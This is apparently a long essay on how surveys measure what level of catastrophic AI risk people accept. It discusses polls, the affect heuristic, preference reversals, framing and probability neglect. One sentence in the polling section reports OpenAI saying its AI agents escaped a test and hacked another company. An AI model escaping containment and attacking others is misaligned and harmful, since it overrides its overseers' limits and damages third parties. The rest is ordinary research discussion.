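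The Quinnipiac answers also suggest that many people will live with a risk they take seriously. Of the respondents, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but only 30% chose to stop developing it, so at least 43% were concerned and did not choose to stop. This is close to what the Health and Safety Executive called tolerating a risk. However, tolerating a risk requires trust in whoever controls it, and 74% of the same sample had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some of the 43% may also have thought the danger was real but tiny.

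### How much the format explains

In every poll that set safety directly against speed or innovation, most people chose safety. These polls covered two countries. Campaign groups, including the Future of Life Institute and the Safe AI Campaign, paid for some of them and may have chosen favourable wording, but polls from news organisations and a university found similar majorities.

News about AI may have raised the September 2026 figures. OpenAI had said that its AI agents escaped a test and hacked another company, and 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos sample had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society had risen from 36% to 39% in a month. But the public already preferred caution before the worst of this news. The Harris poll found 77% in favour of going slowly more than a year earlier, and SARA's researchers had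 finished their technical report by November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026).

The survey format could account for much of the size of these majorities. Respondents give up nothing by choosing a delay in a survey, and few people would vote against "safely" or "responsibly". None of the questions mentioned a person who would die waiting for a cure. A patient with incurable cancer might still answer as the others did, but pollsters make the risk easier to refuse when they describe only the danger, or sum up the benefits in a word such as "breakthroughs".

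A refusal on the 1% question shows only that someone's limit is below 1% for those benefits. The person might accept 0.9% or refuse one in a billion, so the answer doesn't help a regulator choose between 0.1% and 0.001%. Researchers could learn more by randomly dividing a large sample into groups, offering each group the same benefits at a different risk, from 10% down to one in a million, and finding the risk at which half the group accepts. Naming a figure may influence the answers, so it would also be worth asking some people to supply their own.

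## How do feelings shape the trade-off between AI's benefits and its risks?

Deciding whether 20 more years of life are worth a 1% risk of catastrophe requires judging both the benefit and the risk. Psychologists have found that people often don't judge these separately, but see a technology they like as safe and useful and one they dislike as dangerous and useless. If people judge AI this way, their answers about acceptable risk may mostly reflect whether they like AI. AI experts' ratings show the same tendency, though less strongly by some measures.

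### One feeling behind two judgments

Large risks usually come with large benefits. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that societies tend to ban dangerous things that are of little use. Most of the dangerous things that remain legal are therefore useful. Yet people usually rate riskier things as less beneficial. They consider alcohol, smoking and food additives very risky and not very beneficial, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays very beneficial and not very risky.

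In *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) used two measures and found a robust tendency for people to see activities and technologies they consider riskier as less beneficial. They linked this tendency to people's overall opinion of each activity or technology. People who liked an activity tended to rate its risks as low and its benefits as high.

To explain this, Finucane and colleagues proposed the affect heuristic, in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing from one overall feeling about it. In psychology, "affect" is a feeling that something is good or bad, and a heuristic is a mental short cut. Someone asked how risky nuclear power is might picture a cooling tower and feel uneasy. Consulting that unease is easier than listing the pros and cons, so the person answers "very risky". When asked next how beneficial nuclear power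 is, the person consults the same unease and answers "not very".

This shortcut is poorly suited to advanced AI, because AI's largest benefits and risks may come from the same abilities. A system that can design new medicines may also be able to design new pathogens. People who see AI as either safe and useful or dangerous and useless will miss that it may be both useful and dangerous, which is what makes its acceptable level of risk hard to judge.

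### Ratings under time pressure

The inverse pattern could also arise if people weigh the pros and cons carefully and then report the balance, whether they are asked about risks or benefits. Someone who has concluded that pesticides do more harm than good might call them "very risky" and "not beneficial" without relying on a feeling.

Finucane and colleagues tried to rule this out by hurrying people, on the theory that hurried people analyse less and rely more on their feelings. Fifty-four first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars and chemical plants, on scales from 1 to 7. One group had 5.2 seconds for each answer, after which the computer beeped until they responded. The other group had no time limit.

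The correlation between the students' ratings of a thing's risk and of its benefit, averaged over the 23 things, was −0.37 in the hurried group and −0.12 in the other. Alcoholic drinks showed the largest difference, with a correlation of −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it.

This supports the affect heuristic, but only weakly. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for just five of the 23 things. The time pressure was mild, cutting the average time per rating only from about 5.5 seconds to 4.4, and a hurried person could still report a rough balance of pros and cons. The unhurried students also showed the pattern. Within each student's own ratings, leaving out two extreme things, the correlation between risk and benefit averaged −0.45 with time pressure and −0.33 without it.

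### Reading about benefits alone

A second experiment by Finucane and colleagues tested whether information about a technology's risks changes people's view of its benefits, and vice versa. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, then rated them again after reading a short text about each. Each student read only one kind of text, describing high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. For example, the low-risk text on nuclear power described its good safety record and close regulation but not its advantages. A student who judged risks and benefits separately should have changed only the risk rating after reading it.

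After reading that text, the students lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02. Individual students were less predictable than these averages suggest. Across all the texts, the rating a text was meant to change moved in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, the student's other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

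Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people, half of them recruited in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. These are the average changes, on the ten-point scale, in the rating that each text did not discuss:

| What people read about | Rating the text did not discuss | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| High benefits | Risk | −0.62 |
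| Low benefits | Risk | −0.14 |
| High risks | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risks | Benefit | +0.74 |

Reading only about a technology's benefits makes it seem less risky, and reading only about its dangers makes it seem less useful, though these shifts are modest, about a point or less on a ten-point scale. An AI company's advertisements could therefore lower the perceived risk of AI without mentioning safety, and polls that describe only the dangers of AI may make its benefits seem smaller.

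The theory that people judge risks and benefits from one feeling implies that learning a technology is not very useful would make it seem more dangerous, but this did not happen. Efendić and colleagues suggest that risks may arouse stronger feelings than benefits do, or that people may know that useless technologies are seldom dangerous.

They also point out that neither the original experiment nor their own shows that feelings cause the pattern. People may infer one rating from the other, or take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

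### How one feeling can count twice

The following example, with invented figures, shows what the affect heuristic could do to a person's acceptable level of AI risk. Suppose that Maria wants to save as many lives as possible. She believes that a powerful AI system would save 12 million lives through better medicine, and that it carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people. Her limit is the risk at which the expected deaths equal the lives saved:

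12 million ÷ 800 million = 1.5%.

The 1% risk is below her limit, so she accepts it.

She then reads an article about criminals who used AI to cheat pensioners. It doesn't mention medicine or catastrophes, but it makes her feel worse about AI. She now thinks that the system would save only 6 million lives, and that the chance of catastrophe is 2%. Her limit has fallen to 6 ÷ 800 = 0.75%. Before, she expected the system to save 1.5 lives for every life it took, and now she expects it to save fewer than 0.4. This ratio has fallen by a factor of four because the same feeling halved her estimate of the benefit and doubled her estimate of the risk.

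An interviewer can remove part of this effect by asking Maria to suppose that the risk is exactly 1%. She will still refuse, because her limit is now 0.75%. She would accept only if the interviewer also convinced her that the system would save 12 million lives.

Good feelings have the opposite effect. If Maria had read about an AI system diagnosing a child's illness, she might have doubled her estimate of the lives saved and halved her estimate of the risk. Her limit would then be 3%, four times the limit she reached after reading about the fraud, though her values would be the same.

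### German ratings of 71 AI scenarios

Surveys suggest that people's views of AI follow the same pattern. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them working in Germany. Each participant rated 15 of 71 short scenarios of what AI might do within ten years, from improving our health to destroying humanity. They rated each scenario on several scales, including its risk to them personally, its usefulness, and how positive or negative it would be overall.

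The researchers averaged each person's ratings and compared these averages across people. Members of the public who considered AI riskier tended to consider it less useful, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation was weaker among the experts, at −0.30.

The researchers also estimated how much weight each group gave to risks and benefits in its overall judgment. Benefits counted about twice as much as risks for the public (0.70 versus 0.36) and about three times as much for the experts (0.62 versus 0.20).

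The public and the experts look much more alike when scenarios are compared instead of people. Scenarios that seemed riskier on average also seemed less useful, with a correlation of −0.52 for the public and −0.53 for the experts. The weights on risk were also nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. The groups differ in that an expert who worries more than other experts does not necessarily expect much less from AI.

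The list of scenarios explains some of the pattern. "AI divides society" is by definition a harm and "AI improves our health" a benefit, so people can rate them at opposite ends of both scales without relying on feelings.

The participants also worked quickly. Half of the public made 75 ratings and answered other questions in under 9.8 minutes, so they spent less than eight seconds on each rating. The experts took about as long but had fewer other questions, so they may have spent more time on each rating. The Australian experiment suggests that this would weaken the correlation between risk and benefit, so part of the gap between −0.64 and −0.30 could come from differences between the questionnaires.

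Some of the public's answers are hard to explain as careful judgments. On a scale from −100 (useless) to 100 (useful), the public rated AI that creates valuable works of art at −38 on average and AI that destroys humanity at −29. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures people's feelings about each scenario more than careful thought.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed only the public, reports that perceived risk and benefit together explain 96% of the variation between scenarios in ratings of overall value. This could be because people weighed risks against benefits very consistently, or because they drew all three ratings from one feeling. A survey cannot distinguish the two.

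The weight people give to risk may also depend on their country. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* compares 52 people from Germany with 60 from China, using the same scenarios. The Chinese participants were more optimistic about AI, but they gave risks almost as much weight as benefits (0.46 and 0.48), while the Germans gave risks about half as much weight as benefits (0.34 and 0.72). Both groups were small and made up of people the researchers could easily reach, so they may not represent either country.

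### Disagreement about benefits

The public and AI researchers disagree more about AI's benefits than about which of its harms matter most. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers around the world in the summer of 2024 and compared their answers with a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Among the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers, but 36% of the public, did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives. Yet when asked to pick AI's negative impacts from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

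If feelings alone explained the answers, we might expect people who see few benefits in AI to worry about different harms as well. But even if the researchers and the public agreed on which harms come first, the researchers may still have considered all of them less serious. The comparison is also weak because only about 5% of the invited researchers completed the survey, and the public answered about a year earlier, when most people had little experience of AI chatbots.

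People who see no benefits in AI have no reason to accept any risk from it. If Maria thought that the AI system would save nobody, her limit would be zero, however little she feared a catastrophe. Researchers who asked only for her limit could mistake her doubts about the system's medical benefits for an extreme aversion to risk.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and others in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists considered AI both very risky and very beneficial, compared with 21% of the public. People who hold both views are in the best position to recognise that acceptable risk involves a trade-off.

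Feelings about AI's benefits may matter less for policy than for personal choices. *What governs attitudes towards AI* analyses surveys of 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers who were studying for a master's degree in computer science. The benefits people saw in AI influenced their attitudes towards using it, but not towards governing it. How much catastrophic risk to accept is a question of governance, so people who enjoy using a chatbot will not necessarily accept a higher risk.

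### Do feelings distort people's values or express them?

The affect heuristic threatens premise 3, that laypeople can form adequate judgments about how much risk to accept. To weigh benefits against risks, people need a separate view of each. If both views come from one feeling, people will judge a technology they like to be both more beneficial and less risky, without really weighing the two. They will also respond badly to good reasons. Learning that AI would cure more diseases should make them willing to accept more risk, but it should not make them think the risk is smaller.

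However, feelings can carry values that calculations leave out. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes "risk as feelings", our fast and instinctive reactions to danger, from "risk as analysis", which uses logic and scientific deliberation. The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued in 1994 that people need both. He thought that people learn over a lifetime to attach good and bad feelings to the outcomes they imagine, and that these feelings make their decisions quicker and more accurate. People with certain kinds of brain damage lack such feelings and make worse decisions. Likewise, someone who felt nothing on reading "800 million deaths" would not be the ideal judge of how much risk of those deaths to accept.

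Feelings about how terrible a catastrophe would be can reasonably influence how much weight a person gives it, but feelings are no guide to how many lives AI will save. Suppose that Jonas, like Maria before she read about the fraud, believes that the AI system would save 12 million lives. He considers the collapse of whole societies twice as bad as the same number of separate deaths, so he counts the catastrophe as 1,600 million deaths, and his limit is 12 ÷ 1,600 = 0.75%. Maria has the same limit after reading the article, but only because she mistakenly halved her estimate of the lives saved. A survey that recorded only their limits would not show that hers came from a mistake and his from a value judgment.

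We can't tell from the experiments on the affect heuristic how often people make Maria's mistake, because ratings such as "risky" and "beneficial" mix facts with values. The Oregon students rated how beneficial each technology was "to US society as a whole". A student who took "as a whole" to mean benefit minus harm could reasonably have lowered that rating after reading about nuclear waste. Efendić and colleagues left those words out of the British half of their replication and found no sign that its results differed from those of the American half, which suggests that the wording was not the main cause of the results. A better test would ask people for numbers, such as how many lives AI will save through medicine, before and after they read about AI's dangers.

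Unpleasant feelings can also differ in how they affect judgments of risk. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued in 2001 that fearful people judge risks more pessimistically and angry people more optimistically. *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments* (2025), a replication with 780 Americans, supported their theory for optimism about risks in general, but not for optimism about negative events or for preferences between risky options. If the same is true of AI, fear might affect some of people's estimates of risk without changing how much risk they are willing to take.

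### Are experts any better?

The affect heuristic would be a reason to doubt laypeople's judgment in particular only if experts avoided it. Experts do seem better at judging risks and benefits separately, since the correlation between the two was weaker among the German experts and a larger share of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits. But the evidence does not show that their training is the reason. Of the 119 experts in the German survey, 93 were men, and their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. They had also chosen to work on AI, which people who dislike the technology seldom do.

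Experts' feelings may therefore bias them in the opposite direction. The German experts rated the scenarios as less risky and more useful than the public did, as the affect heuristic predicts for people who like AI, but their greater knowledge could also explain these ratings. Knowledge cannot settle whether experts are right to give risks less weight than the public does, because that is partly a value judgment.

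The University College London survey found that many AI researchers nevertheless put public distrust of AI down to ignorance, according to a researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine. Her own research suggests that people can have nuanced views about AI without knowing the technical details.

Feelings can do more damage when they distort an expert's estimate of a risk than when they distort a layperson's limit on acceptable risk, because many people may rely on the estimate. Suppose the evidence on an AI system points to a 2% chance of catastrophe, but the experts who assess it favor the technology and report 1%. Citizens whose limit is between 1% and 2% would then accept a system they would have refused at 2%, even if feelings had not affected their own judgment.

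## Are stated levels of acceptable risk stable?

A person's limit on AI risk may change even if the facts and the person's feelings about AI stay the same. Few people have asked themselves what chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for longer lives. When an interviewer asks, many have to work out an answer on the spot, and the wording of the question affects the result. Psychologists call such an answer a constructed preference. If most limits on AI risk are constructed, two pollsters could get different limits from the same person on the same day. Anyone defending Premise 3 would then need some way to tell which answer deserves more weight.

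### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed that people can contradict themselves about something as simple as a bet. They gave 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets such as this one:

- The safer bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
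- The long shot offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students chose the bet in each pair that they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who would rather play the safer bet should want more money for it. Yet 73% of the students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

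The students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later contradicted themselves, so they were not just indifferent. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people use different methods for the two tasks. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win and lower it too little to account for the risk, so a $16 prize leads to a high price. To choose between two bets, they can compare the chances directly, and 99% looks much better than 33%. One student said that the long shot's worth changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

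In another experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel, under rules that rewarded honest prices. Eleven still contradicted themselves at least some of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one who had chosen the safer of two bets three times, but had finally priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer and open to the same trades again. Of the eleven students they interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing how they could lose points in this way. The other two insisted that all their answers reflected their true feelings.

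Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference* that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment to discredit it, but found the same contradictions. Later researchers eliminated these contradictions only in markets where people repeated the task, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. People cannot practise accepting a risk of human extinction in this way.

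### Choosing an option and naming a figure

An experiment on road safety comes closer to acceptable risk. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two programmes for a country with about 600 road deaths a year. One would cut deaths to 500 and cost $55 million, and the other would cut them to 570 and cost $12 million. When people chose between the programmes, 67% took the one that would save more lives.

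Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four figures missing, and filled in the figure that would make the two programmes equally good. Someone who filled in $40 million as the price of the more effective programme, for example, evidently preferred the cheaper one at the original price of $55 million. By this method, only 4% preferred the programme that saved more lives.

The researchers suggested that people who have to choose tend to pick the option that is better on the most important point, because that is easy to justify. Someone who has to supply a figure, however, must decide how much money a life is worth.

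Most of the polls that found large majorities for AI safety over speed asked people to choose between options, and so did the Australian question about a 1% risk. If people respond to AI risk as they do to road safety, they would accept more risk when asked to name their own limit than their choices suggest. Researchers could test this, but the test would not show which answer is right.

### Settled values and basic values

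Some preferences are much more stable than this. In a 1991 article, Fischhoff described a range of views about whether people already have values on the topic an interviewer asks about. On one view, people have settled values on nearly any topic, and the interviewer only has to ask clearly. On the opposite view, people have only basic values, such as wanting their children to be safe, and must work out what these imply for the question. Settled values are more likely when people know the issue from experience, have heard others discuss it, and face only a few consequences that they can predict and compare.

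Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, describe a similar range in how readily people can put a price on things. People buy groceries often and can easily price them. Cars and houses are harder to price, and people may have no price in mind for clean air or an endangered species, however much they care about it.

Most people have little more than basic values to draw on when they judge acceptable AI risk. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, and the possible consequences range from a cure for cancer to the collapse of whole societies. Many people also have conflicting interests as patients, parents and workers. Public discussion since 2023 may have helped some of them form a view. Others already have a settled answer. For example, someone who believes that nobody may gamble with humanity's survival will set the limit at zero however the question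 is worded.

### Gains and losses

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. Of 152 students, 72% preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the first, under which 400 people would die. People tend to avoid risks when they think about gains and take them when they think about losses.

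Writers on AI already use both frames. Häggström's taxi passengers are safe and would risk their lives to save five minutes, whereas Bostrom's heart patient is already dying. A pollster could say that rapid AI progress would save 1.15 million people a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, or that slow progress would lead to the same number of deaths. The experiment suggests that the second version would make people more willing to accept a risk of catastrophe. But the choice between the versions may also reflect a moral disagreement about whether deaths from disease are the normal state of affairs or a loss for which people who delay AI are responsible.

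People can also make bad decisions by considering each choice alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to make two choices together. The first was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most popular combination, chosen by 73%, was the certain gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite combination, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When the researchers added up the amounts and asked people to choose between the two combinations, all 86 participants picked the better one.

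This supports Häggström's warning against judging the risk of each AI model separately.

### Answers that ignore size

In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Three groups were told that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds died each year, and they offered $80, $78 and $88 on average. That is 4 cents per bird in the first group and about 0.04 cents in the third. Gregory and colleagues cite a similar finding from Toronto, where people would pay almost as much to preserve fishing in the lakes of a small area as in all the lakes of Ontario.

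Surveys about human safety have the same problem. Beattie, Covey and colleagues (1998), in *On the contingent valuation of safety and the safety of contingent valuation*, reported two studies that asked people how much they would pay for safety improvements. Participants discussed the subject in groups before their interviews and had ample opportunity to revise their answers afterwards, but the amounts they gave still varied far too little with the size of the improvement.

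The difficulty of the task is probably part of the cause. Andersson and Svensson (2007), in *Cognitive Ability and Scale Bias in the Contingent Valuation Method*, tested the cognitive ability of 200 Swedish students and asked what they would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Students with higher ability took better account of the size of the reduction.

This casts some doubt on the 80% of Australians who supported a ten-year delay to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Perhaps nearly as many would support the same delay to cut it from 5% to 4%, which would save 8 million lives on average instead of 36 million. If so, the 80% figure would show that people value safety, but not how much delay they think a given reduction in risk is worth. Ignoring the size of a risk can also be reasonable, since someone who objects to any imposed risk of extinction should give the same answer for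 1% and 0.1%.

### Arbitrary starting points

An irrelevant number can also influence an answer. In a 2003 experiment, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec had 55 students write down the last two digits of their Social Security numbers as if they were a price in dollars. The students said whether they would buy various goods at that price, and then the most they would pay for each. The fifth of the students with the highest digits offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered about $16. Nearly all the students, however, valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Other researchers later repeated a different experiment from the same paper and found a much weaker effect.

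Gregory and colleagues describe an older study of 34 causes of death. One group judged how many times worse or better for society each death was than a loss of $1 million, and another group compared each death with a loss of $10,000. The two groups gave almost identical multipliers, such as 0.91 and 0.89 for a death from alcohol, and the correlation across all 34 causes was 0.94. They agreed on which deaths were worse, but the first group valued a death from alcohol at $910,000 and the second at $8,900.

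For AI, the clearest evidence comes from a follow-up to the 2023 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues, where college graduates put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%. The researchers asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them examples such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning. The median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The examples may have pulled these answers down, but asking for percentages may also have pushed the earlier answers up, because few people think of writing 0.000003%.

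Verbal scales can also mislead. In an early 2023 poll by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 66% of Americans called extinction from AI "not at all likely". When the organisation asked for percentages that June, the median answer was 15%, although the most common was about 1%.

These are estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, not limits on how much risk people would accept. But people who state a limit have to use the same scales, so the same person might give 1% on one form and one in a million on another.

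### One AI risk in four formats

Suppose that an AI project carries a constant yearly risk of a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of the world's 8 billion people, and that the risk adds up to 1% over the 75 years to 2100. A pollster could describe it in any of these ways:

| Format | Description |
|---|---|
| Yearly chance | Each year there is a 1 in 7,500 chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people. |
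| Chance by 2100 | There is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by 2100. |
| Expected deaths | On average, the project will cause 8 million deaths by 2100. |
| Comparison with flying | Each person's risk of dying from the project is the same as from taking 400 flights a year. |

The last figure uses Noetel's estimate of a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight. Each person would have a one-in-ten chance of dying if the catastrophe happened, so their yearly risk is 1 in 75,000, the same as from 400 flights.

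The yearly chance will probably seem the smallest, because few people will multiply it by 75. A chance by 2100 is easier to compare with other percentages, but a 70-year-old may not care much about the later decades.

Eight million deaths sounds terrible on its own, but less so when compared with road accidents, which would kill roughly ten times as many people over the same period at the current rate. The comparison with flying presents a danger to whole societies as a personal one. Frequent flyers may find a comparison with 400 flights a year reassuring, but people who are afraid of flying will not.

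Not all of these differences would be mistakes. The first two descriptions contain the same information, so anyone who understands both and accepts only one is inconsistent. The other two leave out information. A person who reads only about 8 million expected deaths does not learn that the project will most likely kill nobody, or that it could kill 800 million people at once. Someone mainly worried about the collapse of societies could reasonably accept the project on that description and refuse it after hearing the rest.

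A pollster could include the missing facts in every version and give each version to a separate random group. If most people in each of the four groups rejected the project, a regulator could be fairly confident that the public rejects it. If the majority answer changed between versions, the regulator could not learn what the public thinks from any single version.

### Is there anything to measure?

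People have values that rule out some answers to how much AI risk is acceptable, even if those values do not pick out a single number. Grether and Plott wrote that preference reversals suggest "no optimization principles of any sort" behind even the simplest choices. If that were true, there would be no point in asking people the question. But the contradictions in these experiments are predictable, and people reject an option once they can see that it is worse in every respect.

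Surveys can perhaps at least show how people rank their options. The study of 34 causes of death supports this, as does a survey by Hammitt and Tunçel (2023), in which almost 90% of people ranked three ways of reducing their risk of death consistently. That result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who decided the three pairwise comparisons by tossing a coin would produce a consistent ranking 75% of the time. With the bets and the road programmes, however, the ranking changed with the method. Rankings seem fairly reliable as long as everyone answers the same kind of question, so a regulator should not compare rankings from surveys that asked in different ways.

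Gregory and colleagues draw a more constructive conclusion, that interviewers should help people build an answer. They think survey designers should work as architects, "not as archaeologists". An interviewer would first find out what matters to people and then ask about each consideration separately. In the previous section, Jonas's beliefs and values implied a limit of 0.75%. If he also says he would accept at most 0.1%, the interviewer can point out the gap and ask which answer he wants to change. He might decide that 0.1% was too strict, or that a catastrophe is 15 times as bad as the same number of separate deaths, instead of twice as bad.

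The method would also help with people who refuse to name a number. In one survey that Gregory and colleagues cite, 35% of respondents refused to say what they would pay for cleaner air or gave no answer, even though they valued it highly on other scales.

Interviewers who help people form their answers can also influence those answers. Slovic reports MacLean's similar worry that doctors may shape patients' preferences when they explain the options. Careful procedures do not always work either. Participants in Beattie and colleagues' studies discussed the issues and could revise their answers, but they still neglected the size of the risk.

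Payne, Bettman and Schkade proposed a kind of building code for researchers in 1999, a set of checks for known faults such as leaving out an alternative. Two teams could also interview similar people separately and compare the results. Gregory and colleagues' approach seems the best of these for AI, because a society that develops the technology will accept some level of risk anyway, and people can examine the reasons behind an answer built in this way. But nobody should present the answer as what the public thought all along. Fischhoff expected such interviews to provide only general guidance about the trade-offs most people would accept.

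### Do experts construct their thresholds too?

Experts are also vulnerable to wording. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal between lives saved and lives lost among university teachers and doctors.

 

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that gave AI researchers one of three versions of a question about extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% when the question asked about any future AI advances, and 10% when it asked only about humans' inability to control advanced AI. The second figure should not be higher, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome. Karger's AI experts and superforecasters also gave percentages, so a "1 in X" question might have lowered their estimates too.

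AI companies' thresholds also look partly constructed. xAI and OpenAI each define severe harm by a number of victims or a sum of money. xAI's threshold equates one death with $10 million. If OpenAI's means at least 1,000 people or $100 billion, it equates one victim with $100 million. The companies may disagree about the value of a life, but it seems more likely that both chose round numbers.

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mostly copied limits from other industries or countries, so earlier numbers may have served as their starting points. Whether a limit permits a project also depends on the format in which the limit is stated. In the example of the four formats, each person's risk of death is 1 in 75,000 a year, which falls within the band that British nuclear regulators consider potentially tolerable. The Dutch formula, which is based on the number of deaths in a single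 accident, would forbid the same project by a very large margin.

Regulators must publish their limits, defend them to critics and apply them to more than one case, so they have more chances than survey respondents to notice a contradiction. Most AI companies have not yet stated an acceptable probability of harm that anyone could check for contradictions.

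## How far does factual misunderstanding distort judgments of acceptable risk?

Someone could give the same answer however a pollster worded the question and still be badly wrong about AI. Whether a risk seems acceptable depends on how large a person thinks it is, what they expect to gain from taking it, what else they think society could do, and what they think the technology is. Laypeople can be mistaken about all of these facts. According to Premise 4, researchers and public bodies can separate out or correct such mistakes. The objection is that an interviewer hears only the final judgment, which combines beliefs and values, and cannot work out what the person would have said if they had known the facts.

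Suppose that Anna and Ben have identical values. Both want whichever option costs fewer lives, and care about nothing else. A government asks them whether to build a powerful AI system now. Anna believes that the system would save 12 million lives through better medicine, that it carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people, and that waiting would not make it safer. She expects 8 million deaths on average, so she says yes. Ben shares all of her beliefs except one, and any of these differences is enough to make him say no:

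| Ben's different belief | His calculation |
|---|---|
| The chance of catastrophe is 3% | 24 million expected deaths, 12 million lives saved |
| The medicine would save 4 million lives | 8 million expected deaths, 4 million lives saved |
| Waiting five years would cut the risk to 0.1%, though 2 million fewer patients would be saved | Building now saves 4 million lives on balance, and waiting saves 9.2 million |

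A mistake about what AI is can have the opposite effect. If Ben thinks the operators could always switch the system off in time, he will put the risk near zero. He will then accept projects that Anna would refuse, such as one that she thinks would save only 6 million lives at the same 1% risk.

If two people share the same values but judge a risk differently because one misunderstands the facts, a regulator who counted only their answers would mistake this for a moral disagreement. The objection to relying on lay judgments requires such mistakes to be common enough to change many verdicts and too hard to separate from values for researchers to remove. It does not require most laypeople to be this badly informed.

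### Very small chances

Some people who say that AI's risks are acceptable have no risk in mind. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities polled Americans on the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the average was 26%, but the pollsters estimated that 13% of the public would put the chance at exactly zero. Someone who answers zero and supports AI development has not accepted any risk, while someone who objects because they put the chance at 26% may still be willing to accept a fairly high risk. The pollsters also warned that respondents may not fully understand what their percentages imply.

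People misjudge small risks even when they are given correct numbers. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) cites a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt when told that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 40,000 trips, roughly a lifetime's travel by car, that chance adds up to 1%. *Risk Perceptions* (Bostrom, 1997) notes that laypeople seem to underestimate how much risk accumulates over repeated exposures.

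People also tend to sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe". In insurance experiments, they would pay little or nothing for coverage when the chance of a loss was below some threshold, and far more than the average loss when it was above. Two people with slightly different beliefs about AI could be on opposite sides of such a threshold and give completely different answers about whether its risk is acceptable.

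### Probability neglect

A person can also know the right probability of an outcome but give it very little weight, reacting mainly to how bad the outcome would be. Sunstein calls this probability neglect and thinks it is worst when the outcome arouses strong emotions. The availability heuristic, by contrast, gives people a wrong idea of the probability.

His clearest evidence is a 2001 experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. Some participants imagined an experiment in which they might lose $20, and others imagined one in which they might get a short, painful but harmless electric shock. They said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. These are the median answers:

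| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about ten cents. Emotion may not fully explain people's answers. Anyone can work out what a chance of losing $20 is worth, but a shock has no market price. Some people may therefore have named a similar modest sum for both the 1% chance and the near-certain shock because they had no better basis for an answer.

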